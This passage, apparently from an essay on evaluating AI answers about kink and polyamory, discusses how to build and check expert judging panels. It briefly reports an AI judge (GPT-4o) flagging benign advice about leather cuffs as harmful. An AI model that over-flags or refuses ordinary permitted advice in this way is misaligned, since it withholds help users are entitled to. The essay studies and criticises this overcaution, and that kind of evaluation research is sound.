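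Averaging scores works badly when judges disagree on principle. Suppose four polyamory educators rate an answer that tells Claire her veto is unfair. The two who reject all vetoes give it 5 out of 5, and the two who accept disclosed vetoes give it 1. The average of 3 suggests a mediocre answer, though none of the four thinks it is mediocre. Jafari and colleagues warn that averaging this way erases the professional philosophies behind the scores. The panel should therefore deliberately recruit from rival schools and report each school's scores separately. For kink, that means recruiting both people who teach breath play and people who ban it.

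High agreement between raters isn't proof of good judgement either. *SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbots had broken rules on harmful content. In one example, GPT-4o marked an answer as harmful for recommending that a couple start with simple equipment, such as leather cuffs, and make sure that a partner was comfortable with a gag. Across the paper's tests, GPT-4o agreed closely with three in-house safety experts (kappa above 0.8). The rule covered anything "sexually explicit or inappropriate", and people can apply a rule like that consistently without learning whether the advice would hurt anyone.

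Judges from inside a community have a similar limitation. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three experts from each community compared a model's replies with real ones, partly on how well each reply fitted the community's norms and tone, so a reply could do well by repeating a mistake common in the community.

### Do insiders understate danger?

A developer might object that people who love rope are poor judges of its risks. The objection has some merit, because educators are mostly people who kept practicing, while some of those who got hurt gave rope up. Educators can also draw the wrong lesson from shared experience, as with the mistaken belief that rope high on the arm is safe.

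But insiders wrote many of the strictest warnings about rope and breath play. Selling classes may even encourage educators to exaggerate danger, because "don't try this until someone has taught you" is good advice that also promotes their classes.

Outsiders can overstate or understate danger. The usual reply is that they overstate it, as the judge that flagged leather cuffs did. Doctors may also overstate it, since they treat the man with kidney failure but don't see the thousands of people who only have bruises. Outsiders may understate the danger of choking, which is so common among young adults that a 22-year-old rater might see nothing wrong with cheerful instructions for it.

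The panel could test both claims by planting errors in the answers. Half would understate a danger, such as "rope near the shoulder can't hurt the nerve", and half would exaggerate one, such as "people who enjoy spanking usually need therapy". In an invented example with 20 of each, educators catch 12 understatements and 19 exaggerations, while clinicians catch 17 understatements and 11 exaggerations. Both claims would then be right, and a developer who relied on only one group would train its model to repeat that group's mistakes.

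The test works only where the facts are well established. Researchers know enough about the radial nerve to plant a false claim about it, but nobody knows how often people fall from suspension, so the panel couldn't tell which judges were right about that risk.
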